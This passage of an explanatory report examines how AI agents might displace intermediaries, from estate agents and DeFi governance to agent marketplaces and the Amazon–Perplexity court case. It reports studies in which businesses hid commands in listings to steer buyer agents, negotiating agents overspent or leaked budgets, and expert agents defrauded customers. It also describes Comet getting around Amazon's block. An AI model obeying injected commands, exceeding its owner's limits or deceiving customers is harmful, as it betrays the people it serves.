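The size of the commission mattered too. Compared with homes offering more than 2.5%, those offering exactly 2.5% were 3 percentage points less likely to sell, and those offering less than 2.5% were 8 points less likely. Nobody recorded which homes agents showed their clients, but all of these results are hard to explain without steering.

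Steering also helps explain how fees stayed high in a trade that was easy to enter. A new firm that undercut its rivals needed their cooperation to find buyers, and low-commission homes listed by new independent firms had a further 2-point penalty. Among firms that entered from 1999 onwards, those with low commissions were less likely to reach the top quarter of their local market by revenue. Larger offices bought proportionately fewer low-commission homes for clients. Barwick and colleagues roughly calculate that the behaviour of the six largest chains could account for about 40% of the fall in a low-commission home's chance of selling.

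These findings are about an older system, and they explain what agents charged better than why sellers used agents at all. The 2024 settlement removed these offers from the database, but commissions did not collapse. Steering through the database was therefore probably not the only thing that kept fees up, although sellers can still make such offers elsewhere.

### Finance without intermediaries

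Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is a useful test because its developers set out to replace intermediaries with software. People trade, lend and invest through smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The programs run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On a typical decentralised exchange, a formula sets the price and no broker has to find a buyer for each seller.

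*DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, 2021), written for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that full decentralisation is impossible. Contracts can't cover every situation, so firms give someone the authority to decide when the unexpected happens. Code has the same limitation, which the paper calls "algorithm incompleteness", so DeFi platforms need a way to change their rules and set priorities. Usually the holders of governance tokens vote, much as shareholders do, and these holders often include the platform's developers.

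The blockchains underneath also tend to concentrate power. Under proof of stake, the people who confirm transactions put up coins as a stake, and a larger stake gives them a better chance of earning the next reward. Their running costs are mostly fixed, so those with larger stakes keep a larger share of their income. If one person earns $1,500 and another with ten times the stake earns $15,000, and each spends $1,000, the first keeps a third of their income and the second keeps 93%. Many blockchains also gave insiders a large share of the first coins.

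By late 2021, software could already match crypto traders automatically, but this had not been enough to draw most of them away from exchanges run by companies. Decentralised exchanges, which use such software, handled less than 10% of trading on crypto exchanges. They also seemed to cost more to use, especially for small trades.

Lending was even more limited. DeFi lenders usually do not know who the borrower is, and no bank or public insurer stands behind the loan, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. A family that wanted to borrow $400,000 for a house would already need more than $400,000 in cryptoassets. A bank can lend to that family because it can check their income and absorb a loss if they stop paying. DeFi also depended on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issued these tokens and managed the reserves,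 so an ordinary intermediary still held the money.

More recent studies have found that votes are highly concentrated. *Who to regulate?* (Born, Gati and colleagues, 2026) examines four DeFi protocols: Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap. According to the ECB, which published the paper, around half or more of the governance tokens were linked to the protocols or to exchanges. Whale Alert's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* (2026) reports that the 100 largest holders had over 80% of each protocol's tokens. The data are from November 2022 and May 2023. The figures probably overstate how concentrated ownership is, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers.

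*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, examined who can cast the votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions through token votes and include many DeFi platforms. Token holders can delegate their votes to a representative. Across 52 DAOs, the largest delegate controlled a median of about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest controlled a median of about 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates could reach the minimum turnout for a valid vote, the largest could reach it alone. That delegate could not necessarily pass a proposal, though, because a valid vote can still fail.

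Some of this concentration comes from features that developers added for good reasons. Delegation, for example, saves token holders from studying every proposal. But *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) finds that delegation, staking and token registration all help to concentrate voting power. Madhwal and colleagues also describe guardians and security councils that can pause operations or cancel decisions in an emergency. Aramonte and colleagues thought DeFi would need people with this kind of authority to handle unexpected events.

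A DeFi trade can go through without anyone approving it, even when votes are concentrated among a few large holders. In that sense, software removed the broker. But these holders can change the rules that every trader depends on, and it may be difficult to hold any of them liable. Roughly a third of the top voters in the four protocols were not publicly identifiable, according to Whale Alert. The Defiant, a crypto news site, quotes Born and colleagues' conclusion that it is "not always clear who in the end is responsible".

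### If search and bargaining become nearly free

The explanations have different implications for a market in which AI agents can contact every seller and negotiate at almost no cost.

| Why the intermediary survived | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| It saved people contacts | It loses its fee for introductions |
| Everyone else already used it | It weakens if agents can search all its rivals at once, and stays strong if they cannot |
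| It could judge quality and had a reputation to lose | It loses sales of standard products and keeps those where quality is hard to check |
| It paid when something failed | It survives, perhaps as an insurer or guarantor that leaves the searching to others |
| The law required a licensed person | It survives until the law changes, even if software does most of the work |
| It controlled the listings | It survives if it can keep agents out or charge them for access |
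| It steered clients away from cheaper rivals | It loses business to rivals if agents show clients every option, but not if agents earn commissions too |

Free bargaining might also make prices harder to discover. When a shop posts a price, a customer can decide whether to buy without knowing anything about the shop's costs or its other customers. If every pair of agents negotiates privately, there may be no posted price. *Market Microstructure and Informational Efficiency* argues that when traders set prices strategically, a market needs intermediaries for people to reach the competitive outcome knowing only prices. Market-makers, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, can provide those prices. On that theory, some intermediaries would remain useful even if finding and bargaining with a partner took no time or money.

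Home sales would be a good place to compare several of these predictions. Suppose owners could list their homes in the shared database themselves, and AI agents could arrange viewings and negotiate. If most owners then stopped hiring estate agents, that would suggest estate agents had survived mainly because they controlled listings and coordinated sales. If most owners still hired one without being legally required to, trust or liability would be a more likely explanation. Flights are a weaker test, because a seat is a standard product and airlines already sell directly to travellers.

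## Which of an intermediary's jobs can AI agents do?

AI agents would hurt some intermediaries more than others by making search and bargaining easier, but only if the agents are good at both. Since 2025, researchers have let agents buy, sell and negotiate in simulated markets and one real market. The agents were fairly good at finding partners and agreeing on prices, though some of their habits were expensive. They were worse at judging whom to trust.

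### The case for elimination

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents for much the same reasons they hire human ones, either because the agent's time costs less than their own or because the agent is better at the job. Good human agents can charge a percentage of the price because their time is scarce. An estate agent who spends Saturday with one client cannot spend it with another. An AI provider can run a million copies of its best negotiator, and selling a $2 million house need not cost it more than selling a $200,000 one. Important deals might still be expensive if an agent gets better results by using more computing power.

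Shahidi and colleagues describe three stages of adoption. People first give agents single tasks, such as comparing mortgage offers, and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Agents then take over the routine steps, while people focus on judgement and oversight. In the third stage, businesses rebuild the process around agents, for example by letting a buyer's agent deal directly with a seller's. A travel website would keep its role in the first two stages, because agents still book through it, but could lose that role in the third.

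They expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already pay for help or use large matching platforms.

| Feature of the market | Examples | Who helps now | What an AI agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot is at stake | Homes, jobs, investments | Estate agents, headhunters, financial advisers | Reads every document without tiring |
| There are very many possible partners | Dating, freelance work, rentals | Tinder, Upwork, Airbnb | Looks at thousands of options instead of a sample |
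| Options take effort to judge | Start-up funding, college admissions, business purchasing | Consultants, matching services | Reads every review and compares every feature |
| One side knows more | Used cars, insurance, legal services | Brokers, comparison sites | Checks sources against each other |
| One side has more practice | Home buying, weddings, estate planning | Professionals who do it often | Draws on millions of earlier deals |

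The claims in the last two rows are the boldest, because they concern trust as well as search. If an agent could spot a bad used car from its photographs, service history and past prices, buyers would no longer need a dealer to spend $300 on an inspection. But the agent could detect only faults that show up in that data.

Rothschild and colleagues base their case on agents' ability to converse for businesses and customers. A caterer's website usually has only a contact form, and a person has to follow up, but a service agent could answer at once. Someone who changes tax preparers has to explain her finances again, which is a good reason to stay with the old one, but an assistant agent could explain them for her. Even the intermediaries that survived would then find it harder to keep customers who stayed only because switching took effort.

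*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild's published comment on Shahidi and colleagues' paper, argues that their list fits the first two stages better than the third. Once agents deal with each other, the gains may come from huge numbers of tiny purchases, such as a single fact from a news article for less than a cent. People wouldn't bother with such purchases, so most of these markets would have no old intermediary to eliminate.

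*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that agent-to-agent markets do not yet dominate anywhere, and attributes this more to institutions than to the models. It is unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, much business data is hard for software to use, most systems assume a person is using them, and large firms have little reason to disrupt their own businesses.

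### Finding a seller

The most detailed test of search is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Microsoft researchers. They built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, and an AI agent represented each customer and each business. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered certain items and amenities, such as crispy flautas and live music, at the lowest price. It could search, send messages, receive offers and pay.

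The researchers scored each purchase in dollars, as the order's value to the customer minus the price she paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the average price was $20, the right meal for $18 scored $22. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the required live music scored minus $15.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total when the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses. The agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of amenities.

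Customers did worse when agents had longer lists of search results, which casts doubt on the idea that agents can look at thousands of options. As the number of results rose from three to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its results.

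The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and seldom chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, at 60% against 13.3%. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good. But if they differ, a restaurant in such a market could gain more by replying sooner than by cutting its prices.

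A marketplace could reduce this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a similar remedy for stock markets, the frequent batch auction, which treats all orders within a short interval as simultaneous. In the marketplace, customers would wait a little longer for offers, and somebody would have to enforce the deadline.

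The models in *Magentic Marketplace* are now old, but more recent studies also find that the order of options matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards whichever option comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a September test of booking agents, requires a model to overcome the first-offer effect before its preferences can be measured. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical descriptions. Listing a tool first raised its share of one model's choices by about 72 percentage points, but Claude preferred the second position. These studies test related effects and do not repeat the Microsoft experiment, so the size of the first-offer advantage in current models remains uncertain.

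### Agreeing on a price

Patience gives agents a clear advantage in bargaining. People want to finish negotiating and get on with their day, whereas an agent that costs almost nothing to run can keep going. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

But if both sides have agents, the side with the better one may get the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate with each other on the prices of 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes). Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could within 30 rounds.

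To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers compared deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. Even the buyer's loss could matter for large purchases, because 2% of a $400,000 home is $8,000, not far below what a human buyer's agent usually earns on such a sale.

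Some agents also ignored their instructions. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its budget in 1.7% of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%. When the budget was below the seller's cost, the right move was to walk away, but weaker agents often kept haggling until time ran out. Others told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets generally bargained less hard, so an agent that can see its owner's bank balance might overpay.

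All nine models have since been superseded, but LLM negotiators are still swayed by the first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers of a camera generally got a higher final price if they opened at $550 rather than $520, and buyers paid less if they made the first offer themselves. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds a similar effect in markets with many traders, where the other side's opening offers cluster around the first offer anyone makes.

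These experiments simulated purchases. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a trial with real goods among its staff. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in an office chat channel, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

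The company ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run counted. In two runs, a random half of the participants had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

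The participants did not seem to notice the gap. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had each model as their agent once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who cannot tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it, so they may need reviewers or brokers to help them choose one.

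Project Deal is good evidence that agents can search and bargain over real belongings, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. It is weaker evidence of how agents compare with people, because it had no comparison group of people trading for themselves. Rothschild complains that researchers often judge agents against a near-perfect standard instead of the people they would replace. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, but people also buy things they don't need. The trial also hardly tested trust, because the traders were colleagues and their employer ran the market.

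### One purchase, step by step

Agents from different companies need common standards to do business. Suppose a shopper asks her agent to find noise-cancelling headphones for under $150. The agent first has to reach the shops' catalogues and stock records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents one way to discover and use outside tools and data.

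A shared standard helps with search. It also reduces the number of connections needed, as a hub does, because each agent and each shop has to adopt it only once. An online marketplace reduces connections in a similar way but charges a commission on every sale.

The agent then has to coordinate the purchase with the shop, and two protocols help it do so. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It specifies how an agent passes an order and payment details to a shop, which remains the seller. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, announced in January 2026, covers more of the purchase, from finding a product to support after the sale.

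Payment is also part of coordination. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what the shopper has authorised, which also provides a little trust.

In May 2025, the crypto company Coinbase launched x402, a protocol for small purchases between programs. Suppose the agent wants a laboratory's test report on the headphones. It requests the report, and the laboratory's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins and sends the request again. A third party called a facilitator checks and settles the payment, and the server releases the report. The agent doesn't need an account with the laboratory, but the payment still relies on an intermediary, the facilitator. If the report turns out to be worthless, there is no card-issuing bank to reverse the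 charge.

The agent may also need to check whether a seller is honest. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, sets up three public registries on a blockchain. One gives each agent an identity, another records feedback from its customers, and the third lets independent validators record their checks of its work. These registries are the part of the system closest to an intermediary's role in establishing trust. They can help future customers avoid a dishonest seller, but they don't compensate customers who have already been cheated.

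### Who gets the last pair?

If 50 agents want the last pair of headphones, something has to decide which one gets it. Aldridge compares MCP, x402 and ERC-8004 and finds that they determine whether an agent can reach an item, whether it can pay and whether it has behaved well, but that none of them determines who gets a scarce item.

When several agents want the same scarce item and there is no rule for allocating it, the fastest agent will probably get it. An auction would favour whoever can pay the most, and a lottery would give everyone the same chance, however much they want the item. Ticket sellers already choose such rules when they limit purchases or hold a draw for popular concerts, and they would still have to choose if every fan sent an agent.

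Aldridge proposes a method for allocating products without prices. Ranking hundreds of products is a lot of work even for an agent, so each agent reports only how much its owner cares about a few features, such as sound quality and battery life, and the method assigns products accordingly. In a simulation, ten agents competed for ten different headphones, with one pair of each. When all ten owners had mainstream tastes, the method reported failure because it could not give everyone a better result than a random draw.

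Replacing four of the shoppers with others who had unusual tastes raised the total benefit to 99.1% of the maximum. One shopper still did worse than she could expect from a random draw, and her agent could have got her a better result by misreporting what she wanted. Only 22 of 100 randomly generated markets passed the method's first test for whether a fair allocation was possible. Better software can find a good allocation when tastes differ, but it cannot give the same pair to everyone who wants it.

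### Telling good sellers from bad

*Magentic Marketplace* also tested whether businesses could fool the agents. Some restaurants claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others hid commands in their descriptions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tricks, but GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent their customers' money to the dishonest businesses. Stronger models therefore seem much better at ignoring false claims.

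A good intermediary also has to recognise true claims, which may be harder. In *Advertising to Agents*, agents gave no more weight to claims they could have checked than to plain praise. All five models in an early round of the study preferred sales copy to a neutral description.

Repairs are a harder case, because the customer may never learn whether the work was necessary. If a mechanic replaces a sound gearbox, the car runs well afterwards, so the owner can't tell that the old one was fine. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents played both the experts and the customers in such markets. When they dealt with each other repeatedly, the experts got away with widespread fraud because the customers focused mostly on price. The agents were much less successful at cooperating than people in earlier one-off experiments. They ran on GPT-5.1, so the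 problem is not limited to the weak models of 2024.

Telling the experts to care about their customers made them more honest, but a customer cannot easily check how another company has instructed its agent. She may therefore prefer a garage chain or an insurer that inspects repairs and has a reputation to protect.

Public ratings would help, although they could also concentrate business. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform with 100 agents. The agents with the best ratings captured a disproportionate share of the work, because an AI agent can take many jobs at once, while a popular human freelancer eventually runs out of hours. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 when every agent gets the same amount to nearly 1 when one agent gets almost everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24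 when there were 64 skills, each with its own ratings.

### Splitting up the intermediary

The experiments suggest that agents could take over only part of an intermediary's work. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) make this argument about publishers and record labels in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*. They want AI agents to negotiate licences for writers and musicians, but they do not expect this to make publishers obsolete. Publishers also pay advances, absorb losses, organise marketing, build an audience and lend their reputation to unknown authors, and this work is still needed when licences are cheaper to negotiate.

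Suppose a publisher keeps $40 of every $100 a book earns, and $5 of that pays for negotiating licences. If an AI agent can do the licensing for $1, the author has a good argument for cutting the publisher's share to $35 and paying for the agent herself, which would leave her $4 better off. The remaining $35 would still pay for advances, editing, marketing and the books that fail. Jurcys and Fenwick expect this kind of pressure to make intermediaries justify what they charge for each function.

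The publisher may refuse to split its services. An author who needs the advance may then have to accept the whole package, including licensing she could get more cheaply elsewhere. Unbundling can also remove the money that pays for a less profitable service. If a travel agency funds its emergency helpline from booking commissions and AI agents take the easy bookings, the agency will have to charge for the helpline or close it.

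Jurcys and Fenwick expect agents to work alongside publishers at first, then to form a separate market, and to replace existing licensing only later and in fewer sectors. The best early uses are small digital licences involving many scattered rights holders, where traditional licensing is inefficient or does not exist. They are more doubtful about licensing individual works to train large AI models. One article among billions of pages adds almost nothing to the model, so there would be little to negotiate over even if an agent did it for free.

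### When everybody applies

Making communication easier can also make a market worse. Before AI, applying for a job took an evening, so people applied mostly for jobs they wanted and thought they might get. Shahidi and colleagues report that many firms now receive several times as many applications as in previous years, and they expect agents that write a tailored cover letter for every vacancy to add to the problem.

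Suppose 1,000 people compete for 200 jobs. If each person sends ten applications, each employer receives 50 on average and, at five minutes each, can read them in about four hours. If agents send 100 applications per person, each employer receives 500 and needs about 42 hours to fill the same 200 jobs. Each applicant has reason to send more because everyone else is doing so.

Employers can use AI to do much of the tedious work of reading the applications. Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study in which applicants had better outcomes when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. But a tailored letter used to show that the applicant cared enough to write it, and employers can't recover that information by reading applications faster.

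The same problem could arise in other markets. If 1,000 travellers have their agents contact every hotel in a city, each hotel has 1,000 enquiries to answer. A hotel's AI agent can easily quote prices, but it cannot hold the last room for everyone who might want it or tell which travellers seriously intend to book.

To discourage excessive messaging, Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may charge for posts or limit how many each person can send. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI programs for reading their pages. A small fee discourages people from applying for jobs they don't care about, but it is also harder for someone out of work to afford.

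Another remedy is to replace mass applications with ranked lists. Under a procedure called deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to the employer at the top of her list. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best, up to the number of jobs they have, and reject the others, who then apply to their next choices. An employer can drop someone it has kept if an applicant it prefers applies later. When the process ends, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their final matches.

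Few markets use this procedure, probably because ranking hundreds of employers is tedious. AI agents could do the ranking. Shahidi and colleagues cite experiments in which people described the tasks they liked, and an AI model used the descriptions to rank a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the main theoretical predictions about stability and efficiency still hold when AI agents take part. It also finds that agents exploit procedures that reward lying about preferences, so the choice of procedure matters more than it does with people. Somebody still has to choose the procedure, collect the rankings and stop applicants from entering twice, and employers would probably pay an intermediary to do that.

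## Are AI agents bypassing existing intermediaries so far?

So far, AI agents have changed how people find products more than how they buy them. A shopper may ask a chatbot which headphones to get, but she usually still orders and pays on the website of a shop or marketplace. Agents that place the order themselves are newer and rarer, and Amazon is trying to keep other companies' agents out of its store.

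### Recommendations, visits and purchases

An AI agent can recommend a product, send the shopper to a website that sells it, or complete the purchase. A recommendation may save the shopper a visit to a review or comparison site. If the shopper follows the agent's link to a shop, the agent may have replaced a search engine as the source of that visit. A marketplace such as Amazon loses the sale only if the shopper or the agent buys elsewhere. It still collects its commission when an agent orders through it.

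The clearest figures are for visits to shopping sites. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, says in *AI agents*, a summary of its July 2026 opinion, that less than 5% of these sites' traffic comes from AI agents. It thinks the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. Starting from 5%, the share would have to grow by roughly 40% to 50% a year, much slower than the recent pace. Adobe, which tracks visits to US shopping sites, reported that AI services sent about eight times as many visitors in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier.

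Fast growth can make a small amount of agent traffic look large. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, after the release of consumer agents such as Instinct and Meta's Muse. Agents still accounted for a small fraction of traffic. If they had started at one visit in 100,000, for example, a hundredfold rise would bring them to one in 1,000. Cheq also sells a service that verifies shopping agents, so it benefits if retailers think agents are common.

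Visits are a poor guide to purchases. Someone who reads a chatbot's recommendation and then types in the shop's address counts as an ordinary visitor, while someone who clicks a chatbot's link and buys nothing counts as AI traffic. An agent working inside the shopper's browser can be indistinguishable from the shopper, so traffic counts may miss some of the agents that make purchases.

Completed purchases through AI agents seem to lag well behind product recommendations. The Autorité de la concurrence found that people in France could already get recommendations from AI agents, but might not yet be able to buy without leaving the agent. In the United States, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. In March 2026 it scaled the feature back, left payment to the shops' own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products.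 Even at launch, Instant Checkout did not bypass the marketplace, because those sellers still traded through Etsy.

*Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research in which people seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their spending. They may change their minds once their friends have tried it, as many people did about entering card numbers online.

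### Block, build or admit

Retailers can block outside agents, build their own, or let outside agents in. Some do more than one of these, such as Amazon, which blocks outside agents and builds its own. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) describes two of Amazon's tools: Rufus, which recommends items and manages shopping carts, and Buy For Me, which lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app.

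In September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, its new AI assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

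Shopify, whose software merchants use to run their own online shops, gave Muse access. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) sees this as the first sign of a split in which retailers like Amazon want to keep control of shoppers' attention. They can sell that attention to advertisers and use it to suggest extra purchases.

The two companies' choices make sense given how they earn money. Amazon earns commissions from outside sellers and also charges them to show their products prominently. Suppose that on a typical $40 order Amazon earns $6 in commission, $2 from adverts the shopper clicked on the way, and $1 from something extra she put in her cart. If an agent goes straight to the right product, Amazon earns only the $6. If 100 existing customers each place one such order through an agent instead, Amazon loses $300 and needs 50 additional orders at $6 each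 to make that up. It may struggle to find them because so many people already begin their shopping there.

Shopify makes its money mostly from merchants' subscriptions and fees on the payments they receive. If the payment fee is 3%, a $40 order brings in $1.20 whether a person or an agent places it. Few people begin a search for headphones at Shopify, so it has much less advertising income to lose than Amazon and many customers to gain. An agent that compares Amazon with thousands of independent shops would help Shopify's merchants and weaken the advantage Amazon gets from already having so many buyers and sellers.

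Amazon could lose information as well as advertising. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that shopping sites lose access to data on customers' behaviour when purchases go through an agent, and that this could make their service worse. For example, a shop that sees only the final order doesn't learn which products the customer rejected.

### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, began a year before Amazon blocked Muse. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store.

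In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, then sued in November.

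Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court reasoned that a customer's permission for the Assistant to use her account did not amount to permission from Amazon.

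The ban never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on the day it was due to start. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

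### Who enters Amazon's computers?

The appeal depended on how Comet shops. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find headphones. Comet runs on her computer and, like any other browser, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse it and send back an instruction, such as which link to follow. Comet follows the link, Amazon sends the next page, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

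Amazon's servers therefore deal with the customer's own browser, under her own login. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, explains that a browser agent needs access to the user's passwords and cookies (the small files that keep her logged in) to make transactions as her. The company that runs the AI model does not need to receive them. Perplexity could still have disclosed the agent to Amazon in the user-agent string, a short label that browsers send with each request. It declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

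On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They reasoned that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so it cannot be the one accessing Amazon's computers. They found that Perplexity did not access them either, because it only received screenshots and sent instructions. They concluded that the customer accesses them, with the Assistant's help.

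The technical details were decisive. The clearest description of them in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) comes from a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others said that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. The judges found this consistent with both companies' accounts. They did not decide whether the Assistant is more like a browser that fills in an address, as Perplexity argued, or more like a human shopper, as Amazon suggested, citing Perplexity's own marketing.

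Earlier cases reached different results. The Ninth Circuit found Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. In a case involving BrandTotal, a district court refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but neither connected its maker's servers to the website's.

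The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, customers might commit a crime by using an AI browser, because the law carries criminal penalties. Under the rule of lenity, courts are supposed to interpret unclear criminal statutes in the accused's favor. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that courts applying the CFAA tend to overlook this rule.

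The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The judges also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case.

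### What Amazon can still do

The ruling stops Amazon from using the anti-hacking laws in this way, at least for now, but it doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon can still block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse ten days after the court refused a rehearing. Perplexity's quick response in August 2025 suggests that such barriers may not last long against a determined developer.

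Amazon can also turn to contract law. The judges said in a footnote that their ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit, but a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

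On 21 September 2026 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation could matter a lot, because the appeal ruling depended on what those servers do. The appeals court also judged only Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and the district court could reach a different conclusion after a full examination.

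Contract claims could involve customers, since they are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue these users. He worries that people could run into legal trouble if they had to check every website's rules before visiting it. He also sees why the law might respect Amazon's clearly stated wishes, because websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic. A company is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but it might close their accounts.

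Agents built differently from Comet may get less legal protection. Some agents run a browser on the provider's computers instead of the customer's, so the provider's servers contact the shop directly. OpenAI's Operator worked this way. Cooley notes that a court could find that the AI company itself accessed the website, either because of this direct contact or because the provider has more control over the agent. Providers could therefore differ in their liability under the CFAA even if their agents seem the same to customers.

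### Security and the shopping experience

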